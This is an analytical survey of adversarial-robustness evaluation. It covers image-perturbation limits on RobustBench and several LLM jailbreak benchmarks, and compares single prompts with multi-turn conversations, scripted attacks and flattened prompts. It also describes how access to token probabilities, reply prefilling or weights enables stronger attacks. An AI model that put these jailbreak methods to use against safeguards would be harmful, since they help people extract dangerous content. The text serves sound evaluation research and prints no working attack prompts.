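A norm measures the overall size of a perturbation. RobustBench uses two. Let δᵢ be the change to the i-th value in the image, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, and the l-2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one:

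‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

The l-infinity limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet. The l-2 limit on the CIFAR datasets is 0.5. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the correct label should stay the same for every image within the limit.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 levels, or 3.1% of the range. If a pixel's red value is 100, the attacker may set it anywhere from 92 to 108. That gives 17 whole-number choices for each of the three colours, or 17³ = 4,913 for the pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

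The l-2 limit allows different changes from the l-infinity limit. Under the l-2 limit, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, which the l-infinity limit forbids, but an attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only about 2.3 levels. The l-infinity limit allows every value to change by 8 levels, which gives an l-2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the l-2 limit. Neither limit's set of allowed perturbations contains the other's, so a score on one leaderboard does not bound the score on the other.

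The choice of size can also decide which defence looks better. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, proposed a form of adversarial training that leaves the important parts of each training image untouched. They ran AutoAttack at several l-infinity limits on CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture:

| Limit | Ordinary adversarial training | Redgrave and Czajka's method |
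|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| 1/255 | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 2/255 | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| 4/255 | 66.3% | 63.0% |
| 8/255 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Ordinary adversarial training leads by nine points at 8/255 but is slightly behind at 1/255. These are averages over five training runs, and both differences are larger than the variation between runs. Someone who expects only very small perturbations would choose the classifier that ranks lower at RobustBench's limit.

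### Changes outside the bound

Many simple edits exceed both limits. Covering a white 4 × 4 corner of a CIFAR-10 image with a black patch affects under 2% of the pixels, but it changes each of their values by the full range. Rotating an image by a few degrees does the same wherever a black area moves over a white one. Adding 20 levels to every red value produces a faint tint and leaves all the shapes intact, but the change is two and a half times the l-infinity limit. An attacker may also combine edits, for example by rotating a picture, shifting its colours and then adding fine noise.

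Croce and colleagues do not claim that RobustBench covers such attacks, and they call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations necessary but not sufficient. They started with these perturbations because researchers had studied them most, and they chose limits that match those designers train against. When someone cites a score as evidence about an attacker who can edit photographs freely, that evidence leaves out the attacks RobustBench does not test.

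Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested what happens when the attacker has more options. They ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 defended models. Besides norm-bounded perturbations, the attacks included small spatial distortions, colour changes, elastic warping and JPEG compression artefacts. Some types are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each model with the best one for the attack in question:

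100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P),

where acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc*(P) is the best accuracy that any model achieves under P. They approximated acc*(P) by adversarial training. A model that keeps 30% accuracy where the best keeps 60% therefore scores 50.

The defences had made progress on average across the attacks, but in the worst case all 16 models did worse than random guessing. Although this result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were, it shows that a defence can do fairly well on average while at least one attack remains very effective against it.

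Dai and colleagues also distinguish defences by what their designers know about the test. On RobustBench, designers know the exact type and size of perturbation in advance and can train on it. An attacker outside the benchmark has no reason to keep to that type and size.

### Detecting the perturbations

Other critics argue that RobustBench's limit lets attackers change images too much. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with no defence, attacked it and passed the altered images to a simple detector. The detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how much fine and coarse pattern an image contains. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the image as altered or unaltered.

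AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled the classifier on every image, but the detector caught every altered image. A second version of the detector, which examines the classifier's internal layers, missed 0.33%. The first version also made false alarms. Its published F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, implies that it flagged about 8% of unaltered images if the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered ones.

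Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, search for a small perturbation instead of working within a fixed limit. They also fooled the classifier every time. The first detector missed 53% of the DeepFool images and 43% of the Carlini-Wagner images, which is little better than guessing.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, and that a practical system could filter out most such attacks. But a white-box attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it too, and none of their attacks was designed to do so. Their results at smaller limits show that an attacker could get some way without any new method. A perturbation within 1/255 is also within 8/255, so an attacker is free to choose the smaller one. The table gives the share of images that fooled the classifier and also got past the first detector:

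| AutoAttack limit | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| 2/255 | 9.8% | 41.0% |
| 1/255 | 14.9% | 47.3% |

Simply reducing the perturbation defeats the detector nearly half the time on the larger images. The version that examines internal layers is harder to defeat, and only 6.7% of attacks succeed against it on those images at a perturbation size of 1/255.

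This works because the classifier had no defence and tiny changes were enough to fool it. Such changes would rarely fool an adversarially trained classifier. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, classifiers with ordinary adversarial training lost under four points of accuracy at 1/255, compared with 38 at 8/255. An attacker generally needs larger perturbations to fool a robust classifier, and these are easier to detect, so a detector might add useful protection. Testing this would require attacking the classifier and the detector together. One reason for doubt is that the detector-guided purifier that Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested made its classifier weaker. Lorenz and colleagues have shown that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect when the attack ignores the detector, but they haven't shown that an attacker limited to 8/255 would be caught.

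People can often see these perturbations as well. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people online five versions each of ten bird photographs and asked whether each image had been altered. Participants were right more than 80% of the time at 8/255 and more than half the time at 4/255, but did poorly at smaller limits. The images were 224 × 224, and participants had seen examples and knew what to look for. Visibility matters most where a person checks the images. If no one reviews the pictures that an automated filter screens, an attacker can use perturbations that anyone would notice.

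### Small images and large ones

Most work on RobustBench uses CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, and Lorenz and colleagues found that attacks behave differently on larger ones. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the share of AutoAttack images that got past the first detector fell from 11% on ImageNet pictures of 32 × 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 × 64 and 0.7% at 128 × 128, while DeepFool's share stayed near 50%. Larger images also made the undefended classifier easier to fool. On celebrity face photos, AutoAttack with a limit of only 0.5/255 succeeded 11% of the time at 32 × 32 pixels and 62% at 128 × 128. The same limit can therefore make an attack much harder or much easier depending on the image's resolution.

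Robustness scores do not transfer well between datasets, even when the images are the same size. RobustBench lists a 2023 training method that reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 42.66% on CIFAR-100, with the same architecture, 8/255 perturbation limit and number of synthetic training images (50 million). CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, and accuracy on its unaltered images is also lower, at 75.22% compared with 93.25%.

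### Images that change class

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that attacks within the 8/255 limit sometimes change an image's correct label, which the limit is supposed to prevent. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier had 73.71% robust accuracy, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then tried to label the attacked versions of those images.

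The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four human labellers classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that looked like a different class, and most of the labellers made the same mistake as the classifier.

The people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that the labellers would have got the other 7,371 right, which gives an estimated human score of 90.46%. The study was small, its labellers were hardly independent, and the assumption about the other images is generous. The attack targeted the classifier, so the estimate does not measure how well people would do against images designed to fool them. The perturbations also did not cause every mistake, because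 the labellers sometimes got the unaltered versions wrong too.

A classifier that labelled every valid image correctly and every invalid one wrongly would score 92.7%. A score near 100% is therefore probably unachievable, and might even be a bad sign, since the classifier would have to give the original label to images that now look like something else. If the threat model requires the original label to stay true, H extends slightly beyond T, and robust accuracy can come out too low.

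However, most of the classifier's failures (1,902, or 72%) were on images that people could still recognise. Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The invalid images also come from attacks on one model, and attacks on another model would make different images invalid.

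### Scores near zero

Most ordinary classifiers fail almost completely at RobustBench's settings. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness, which they defined as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without one. They first used PGD and FGSM, a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step, and found a mean robustness of 0.20. The mean fell to 0.04 when they switched to AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order.

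Part of the reshuffling came from models that only looked robust. A group of 19 models trained for 600 passes through the data, without adversarial examples, averaged 0.47 under the simpler attacks, not far below the 0.52 of a group of adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, the first group fell to 0.05 while the adversarially trained group rose to 0.68. A stronger attack with the same limit on perturbation size should not raise a score, so the two tests probably used different limits. If so, the correlation of 0.64 reflects the change in limit as well as the change in attack.

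Hesse and colleagues preferred the simpler attacks for their purposes because AutoAttack left so little difference between ordinary models, and they report that the choice affected almost none of their other conclusions. For a claim about security, the collapse of the long-trained group is a strong reason to prefer AutoAttack. But a test at one fixed perturbation size cannot separate models that all score close to zero. Measuring their accuracy at several smaller sizes would be more informative.

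### The leaderboard in 2026

The model of Bartoldson and colleagues is first on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with a score of 73.71% at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds a step to the same model that suppresses small variations in its internal activations. This raised the score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack using backward-pass approximation lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score. RobustBench ranks by the lower figure, so MeanSparse is second. Readers can easily miss this distinction, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack column and names MeanSparse as the most robust model.

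The leaderboard's standard adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04%, so the best score has risen by almost 30 points. The improvement is real for this dataset, perturbation limit and perturbation type, and few areas of AI security have such a consistent record. Much of the recent gain came from larger models and more data, with the leading model trained on 300 million synthetic images. Dai and colleagues found that trends from tests with a single known attack do not necessarily hold when the attacker can choose among several, so larger models and more data may help less against patches or rotations.

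None of the entries is newer than 2024. This may reflect a drop in submissions more than a drop in research, since designers have continued to publish new defences. Further gains with the same methods would also take a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance on this test with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time.

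The ranking also does not account for the accuracy that robust models lose on unaltered images. The leading model labels 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50%. Across the leaderboard, robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary ones with the same or a similar architecture.

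## Single prompts and conversations

RobustBench limits how far an attacker may change an image. Tests of language models more often limit how an attacker may talk to the model, and many allow only one prompt and one reply. Anyone with a chatbot account can also rephrase a request after a refusal or build on something the model has already said.

### Queries, turns, memory and reaction

The label "multi-turn" covers four features that can occur separately. The attacker may send many queries, the conversation may have many turns, the model's context may include the earlier turns, and the attacker may choose each message after reading the last reply.

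Notation from Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, helps to separate them. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the attacker's messages, A₁, A₂ and so on the replies of the model M, and C any fixed instructions from the developer. In a conversation, the model's nth reply depends on everything before it:

Aₙ = M(C, P₁, A₁, P₂, A₂, …, Pₙ).

If the attacker sends n separate queries instead, the model reads only the current one:

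Aₙ = M(C, Pₙ).

Both attackers have sent n messages, so the number of queries does not distinguish them. Either attacker can also write all the messages in advance or react to the replies, which gives four kinds of attack:

| | Messages written in advance | Each message chosen after reading the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads only the current message | Fixed list of prompts | Search that keeps rewriting a prompt |
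| Model reads the whole conversation | Scripted conversation | Interactive conversation |

A search can send thousands of queries and still be single-turn if the target keeps no history between them. PAIR, an attack from 2023, uses a second language model to refine a prompt based on earlier failed attempts, but each attempt starts a new conversation with the target. In a scripted conversation, by contrast, the target has the earlier turns in its context, but the attacker's messages don't depend on its replies. Software that sends five messages but clears the history after each one is making five single-turn queries, even if its documentation describes them differently.

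The interface also determines whether a conversation can continue after a defence has reacted. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack CYGNET, a defended model that stops answering when it detects harmful content. When the model stopped answering, the public chat page ended the conversation, but the programming interface let users continue. The attackers succeeded on 169 of 240 harmful requests before the defence was triggered and on another 17 afterwards. Their success rate was 70.4% under the chat page's rules and 77.5% under the programming interface's.

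### Where harnesses set the limit

The best-known harness for jailbreaks has room for long searches but not for conversations. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, divided testing into three steps. An attack method writes test cases for a harmful behaviour, the target model completes each one, and a classifier scores the completions. The attack success rate for a behaviour y is the share of test cases that work:

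(1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where xᵢ is the ith of N test cases, f(xᵢ) is the model's completion, and c is 1 if the completion shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences this way.

An attack method can search for as long as its budget allows while it writes xᵢ. But f takes one test case and returns one completion, and the classifier judges that completion alone. The pipeline therefore cannot test attacks that collect parts of an answer over several replies, which is a gap if the threat model includes ordinary chatbot users. A tester could rewrite the completion step to hold a conversation, but would also have to decide which replies to score and how many turns to allow. MT-JailBench and other multi-turn attack benchmarks have required such decisions.

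The length of a reply can affect the result even when a test uses only one reply. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) a model generated could change measured success by up to 30% under the scoring methods that earlier researchers used. They fixed the number at 512 for every test.

A more recent harness also rules out searching against the target. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The attacker submits one prompt, sees one reply and has no further contact with the system. Some of the chosen attacks normally query a model repeatedly to find a prompt that breaks it. Maple and colleagues meant to run such searches only on models outside the test, then send the finished prompts to the systems under test. They acknowledge that prompts tuned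 to one model often work less well on another. They found afterwards that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also under test, so the results may overstate how much that model weakened under attack.

This misrepresents an attacker who can search against the real target, and probably makes the attack weaker. But it fits the benchmark's threat model, which explicitly excludes adaptation and conversations. The benchmark can therefore support a claim about attackers who send one ready-made prompt. Citing it as evidence about chatbot users in general assumes a much wider threat model.

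### Results from the MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues tested eight systems on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. They sent each request in plain form and then in versions altered by jailbreak attacks. They implemented twelve attacks but excluded one from the analysis because the automated judge could not score it properly. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the altered ones. All eight systems have openly published weights, so a real attacker would have options beyond prompting.

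The attacks affected small systems much more than large ones. The three smaller systems, with at most 31 billion parameters, became about 21 points worse under attack. Given the overall average, this implies that the five larger ones became about half a point safer on average. Three systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests.

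Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for these negative results and say that their data cannot distinguish between them:

- The system failed to decode or follow the altered prompt, so it gave a harmless answer for reasons unrelated to safety.
- The system recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused because of that, whatever the prompt requested.
- The judge failed to understand a disguised harmful reply and marked it as safe.
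- The system was genuinely robust, or the settings used to generate replies affected the result.

The results by type of attack partly fit the first explanation. Attacks that used role-play or templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and those that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates were 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks that encoded the text, overrode instructions directly or made small changes to the wording. A system that cannot read an encoded request is safe from it, but a more capable version that can read the request would lose that protection.

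Chance may also have contributed. Each system gave only 264 replies to plain requests, so a rate of 11% has a sampling error of nearly four points in either direction.

A negative result means that the eleven attacks, on average, did worse than asking directly. It does not mean that jailbreaks protect the system, since an attacker who expects them to fail can send the plain request instead.

The judge's errors are a more serious problem for the absolute figures. When Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 859 replies, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because a system that never gave an unsafe reply would then score 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% measured for all eight systems under attack. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than typical ones, so the published error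 rates cannot be used to correct the published scores. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise and rely more on comparisons between systems.

### People in conversation against automated prompts

Li and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that single-prompt tests miss many attacks. Their 2024 study tested defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small model even then, so its success rates are out of date. Its design still matters because people continue to cite the study as a measurement of what conversations add to an attack.

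Li and colleagues hired experienced human attackers and gave them a chat window, with no access to the model's weights or output probabilities. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request. A second person started again if the first only partly succeeded, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on the same 240 HarmBench requests and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

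| Defence | People in conversations | Six automated attacks combined | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 43.4 points |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 65.4 points |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 19.6 points |

For CYGNET, the fourth defence, Li and colleagues had only the developers' reported 0% to set beside their own 70.4% attack success rate. The developers may have given the model different instructions, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly.

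The margins in the table are too large to be sampling error, and the scoring was stricter for human attacks than for automated ones. A human attack counted as a success only if the attacker, a reviewer and an automated classifier all agreed that it had worked. The classifier rejected between 6% and 12% of the successes that reviewers had accepted. An automated attack needed the agreement of only one person and the classifier. Two of the automated attacks also had access to the model's weights, which the human attackers did not have.

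But the study changed the attacker as well as the number of turns. It replaced algorithms running with default settings with people who could draw on experience from earlier commercial work, choose between three levels of randomness in the model's replies and send as many messages as time allowed. To separate the effect of conversation, Li and colleagues would also have needed to test people limited to single prompts and algorithms able to hold conversations. They considered Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates over several turns, but its code was not yet available.

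They also report that 91.62% of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. Attackers were free to continue past the first turn, so this figure includes any attack in which someone began with a harmless question and then sent a prompt that would have worked by itself. Some attacks probably did depend on the conversation, particularly those that reached a harmful result through a series of innocent-looking requests. The study cannot establish how many did, and Li and colleagues propose limiting people to one turn as future work. They present their results as evidence that the defences were vulnerable, and state that they are not making a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks.

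### Scripted and interactive attacks

Human attackers are expensive, so later researchers have tried to store and reuse conversations. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. They trained language models to write the attacker's side, tested the scripts on four other models and kept those that succeeded most consistently. They had another model rewrite borderline scripts and kept the rewrites that succeeded.

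A scripted test takes few resources and is repeatable, since every model receives the same messages. But a script cannot adapt if the conversation takes an unexpected course. If the model refuses the second request, the third may refer to an answer the model never gave. Song and colleagues checked for this by having a language model rate how naturally the conversations flowed, on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-4.1 mini as the target, their scripts scored 0.947, compared with 0.879 for an attack that writes its messages during the conversation. With Llama 3.1 8B, which tends to refuse briefly and end the discussion, the scripts scored lower than that attack, at 0.706 compared with 0.756.

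The scripts also had higher success rates than two attacks that generate conversations for each target:

| Attack | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak scripts | 71.0% | 62.1% |
| X-Teaming | 49.9% | 30.1% |
| ActorAttack | 38.0% | 41.2% |

The comparison mainly shows that scripts chosen after a large search can beat an interactive attack that is allowed few attempts. Song and colleagues gave X-Teaming and ActorAttack a single attempt per request, although both were designed to allow retries or several strategies. The scripts had already been filtered to remove failures. The result does not show that reacting to replies is unhelpful. An interactive attacker can always choose to follow a script, so the strongest interactive attack must do at least as well as the strongest scripted one.

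Old scripts may also work less well on newer models, but the evidence depends heavily on which automated judge scores the attacks. When Song and colleagues sent the human-written conversations from 2024 to GPT-5, one judge rated 8.7% as successful and another rated 42.2%. The same two judges differed even more on some of the team's own scripts, giving success rates of 83.3% and 26.6% against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

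### Whether more turns break more requests

Song and colleagues compared single prompts with conversations in two ways. In the first comparison, attacks succeeded more often in conversations, and the success rate rose with the number of turns. The second covered the five categories where single prompts did worst, and six-turn conversations did up to 44.8 points better. However, a different program wrote the single prompts, so the two sets differ in more than length. Choosing the categories where single prompts did worst also favours large gains, because unusually low scores are often partly bad luck.

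The second comparison started from 50 new harmful requests. Song and colleagues tested the original single prompts and had their trained models turn the same requests into conversations:

| Target | Original prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations succeeded more often than the original prompts on all three models, but longer conversations did not consistently beat shorter ones. A score of 8% means four successes out of 50, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The trained models also rewrote the requests as they spread them over several turns, so a single rewritten prompt might have worked as well. The longer conversations drifted further from the original request, with an average similarity of 0.783 compared with 0.832 for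 the shorter ones.

A much larger test gave results in both directions. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 interactive multi-turn attacks in total. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in findings that suggest a need for more testing. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference |
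|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 points |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 points |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 points |

Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite had almost the same score on single prompts, but in conversations one had the highest attack success rate of all 15 models and the other had the lowest.

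Conley and Chang's paired evaluation ran single-prompt and multi-turn tests on the same models. They do not say that the two tests had the same goals, and their categories suggest otherwise. The single prompts included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories included murder, bomb threats and the extraction of hidden instructions. They also deliberately chose many single prompts that were known to work well. The two tests' rates use different units as well. The multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, not of conversations or goals, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation.

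The negative differences show that something besides the number of turns changed. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send one prompt and stop, so with the same goals, scoring and quality of search, allowing conversations could not have reduced success against Nova Lite from 63.61% to 28.87%. Either the multi-turn attacks had harder goals for that model, or the attackers failed to use single prompts that would have worked, or successes were counted differently. The positive differences could have similar causes, so the 55-point difference for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't measure how much conversation helps an attacker.

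Comparisons within either test are more reliable, because every model faced the same design. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and its single-prompt rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. Differences between models were much larger than differences between multi-turn strategies. Average success for the five strategies ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. The results are good evidence that a ranking from one set of single prompts may not hold for a different set of multi-turn attacks, but they do not show how much of the change in ranking comes from the conversations themselves.

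A cleaner experiment would give one attacker the same goals, number of messages and judge throughout, and vary only whether the model remembers earlier messages. A second comparison could keep the memory but prevent the attacker from reading the replies. Li and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Conley and Chang made neither comparison.

### Flattening a conversation into one prompt

If an attacker could pack a whole conversation into one prompt without losing anything, single-prompt harnesses would exclude very little. Ha and colleagues tested this idea in 2025. They took the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had published and arranged the attacker's messages from each one in a single prompt, using three fixed formats. They then compared the results with the original conversations on four models, all now old:

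| Model | Conversation | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

The headline result, that flattened prompts beat conversations by up to 17.5 points, comes from the last column, which counts a success if any of the three formats worked. The flattened attack therefore had three attempts, while the conversation had one. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may not be able to try every format. A fair test would also have run each conversation three times.

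Results for individual formats were more mixed. Success rose in six of the twelve cases and fell in the other six, with an average gain of just under two points. Ha and colleagues repeated the test on two other collections of conversations. Over all three collections, an individual format did better than the conversation in 22 of 36 cases, worse in 12 and the same in two. Flattening therefore preserved most of the measured success, but whether success rose or fell depended on the model and the format.

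Two features of the comparison favour the flattened prompts. First, Li and colleagues published only the attackers' messages, without the models' replies. The attackers had written these messages in response to other models, so GPT-4o received a fixed script that could not adapt to its replies. Second, Ha and colleagues scored only the final reply in each conversation, whereas a flattened prompt produces one long reply that answers every message. Harmful content from an early turn therefore counts in the flattened version but not in the original conversation.

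Many flattened prompts still produced something harmful, but the most harmful answers were usually rarer than in the conversations. Ha and colleagues scored harm from 0 to 1 and counted any score of 0.25 or more as a success. When only replies with the maximum score are counted, individual formats do worse than the conversations in ten of the twelve cases in the table. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations got the maximum score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the flattened prompts, depending on the format.

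Ha and colleagues suggest that flattening also helps attacks get past safety filters. Their test of one filter, Llama Guard 3, supports this only when the best of three formats is picked for each conversation. The filter let through 66.1% of the original conversations but 56.6% to 58.5% of the flattened prompts, depending on the format. This may be because a flattened prompt shows the filter all the suspicious requests at once.

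Some parts of a conversation have no equivalent in a single prompt. The flattened version is

A = M(C, P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ),

which leaves out all the earlier replies. The model cannot build on an answer it has already given, and the attacker cannot quote it, correct it or ask for more detail. Nor can the attacker read a refusal and change course, because all the messages must exist before the model has replied to any of them. The defence sees something different as well. A system that ends a conversation after a warning sign, as CYGNET did on its chat page, has no conversation to end.

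Ha and colleagues looked for tactics that become less effective when a conversation is flattened into a single prompt. They identify pushing a model to continue after a refusal and inventing moral dilemmas as tactics that rely on several turns, but their counts are too small to establish this. Among 18 conversations that used the first tactic, one fell from a high harm score to zero when flattened, while two rose from near zero to a high score. Among 77 that used moral dilemmas, four fell and 13 rose. All the conversations had also succeeded against some earlier model, so they provide little evidence about conversations where the attacker would have had to change course to succeed.

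Flattened prompts, which combine the messages from a conversation into one prompt, are a useful addition to a single-prompt harness. They used about 60% fewer tokens than the conversations, and any success is direct evidence of a vulnerability. But people first had to find those messages by talking to a model for up to half an hour per attempt. A harness that runs only flattened prompts can reuse these attacks but cannot find new ones of the same kind, and a model that resists them may still fail against someone who adapts to its replies.

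## What the attacker can see and change in the model

Two attackers who send a model the same messages can differ in how much of its workings they can see and what they can change. Researchers usually divide this access into white-box and black-box, but they draw the line in different places. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access as black-box even when an evaluator can switch off the safety filters or use a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse.

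### A ladder of access

The table below divides access into six levels. It draws on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which lists the attacks that each kind of access allows. An API is the programming interface through which customers' software uses a model.

| Access | What the attacker gains | Attacks that become expressible |
|---|---|---|
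| Text output only | Replies to any prompt | Handwritten prompts, automated rewriting, prompts built on another model |
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each possible next token | Searches that keep any change that makes a compliant reply more likely |
| Control of sampling or of the start of the reply | A say in how the model picks tokens, or in its opening words | Searches for rare harmful replies, or making the model continue an answer that has already begun |
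| Fine-tuning through an API | Further training on the attacker's own examples | Training that weakens refusals or restores suppressed knowledge |
| Activations and gradients | The model's internal state, and how its output responds to small changes | Gradient-guided prompt searches, direct changes to the internal state |
| Changes to the weights | A copy to edit freely | Unrestricted retraining, deletion of parts of the network |

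Token probabilities help the attacker because the text of a refusal shows only that the attempt failed. With probabilities, the attacker might see that a new wording raised the chance of a compliant reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, and keep revising the prompt in that direction.

Real products do not always follow the ladder's order. A provider can let users write the start of the model's reply while hiding token probabilities, and a fine-tuning API lets customers change weights they cannot read. A harness is therefore easier to judge if its designers list the exact features an attack may use.

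Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed how much such features mattered for the models of 2024. They adapted their attack to each model and succeeded on all 50 of their harmful requests against every model in their main comparison, with GPT-4 as the judge. OpenAI's API gave token probabilities for GPT-4o, so they could randomly change part of a prompt and keep the changes that made compliance more likely. Anthropic's API hid these probabilities but let users write the opening of the reply, so they attacked Claude that way instead. A harness limited to ordinary prompts and text replies could not have run either attack.

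Providers can also remove features. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models relied on a setting that shifted the reported token probabilities. OpenAI stopped the setting from affecting those probabilities, and both attacks stopped working even though the model was the same. A change like this protects a hosted model if real attackers lose the feature too, but if only testers lose it, the robustness score improves without making users safer.

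These models are all old now, and in FAR.AI's tests of July 2026 two leading models withstood every attack.

### Why more access cannot weaken the best attack

Suppose that access level B offers everything that level A does and something extra, while the target, the goal, the scoring and the budget stay the same. An attacker with B can ignore the extra and carry out any strategy available under A. If T_A and T_B are the sets of attacks possible at each level, T_A lies inside T_B, and so

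V(T_A) ≤ V(T_B).

The inequality applies only when both tests attack the same target, so it can't be used to compare a white-box test of the bare model with a black-box test of the finished product and its filters.

It also describes the best attack at each level, whereas testers measure only the attacks they run. Published results for Llama 2 Chat 7B, a small model from 2023, show how far the two can diverge. Andriushchenko and colleagues collected the earlier success rates and added their own:

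| Attack | Access it used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Text output | 4% |
| PAIR | Text output | 10% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Gradients | 54% |
| Persuasive Adversarial Prompts | Text output | 92% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack | Token probabilities | 100% |

An attack that needed only text beat the gradient attack by 38 points. Part of its lead came from having ten attempts per request, since its success rate fell to 46% with one. Andriushchenko and colleagues had the model's weights but chose a search that used only token probabilities.

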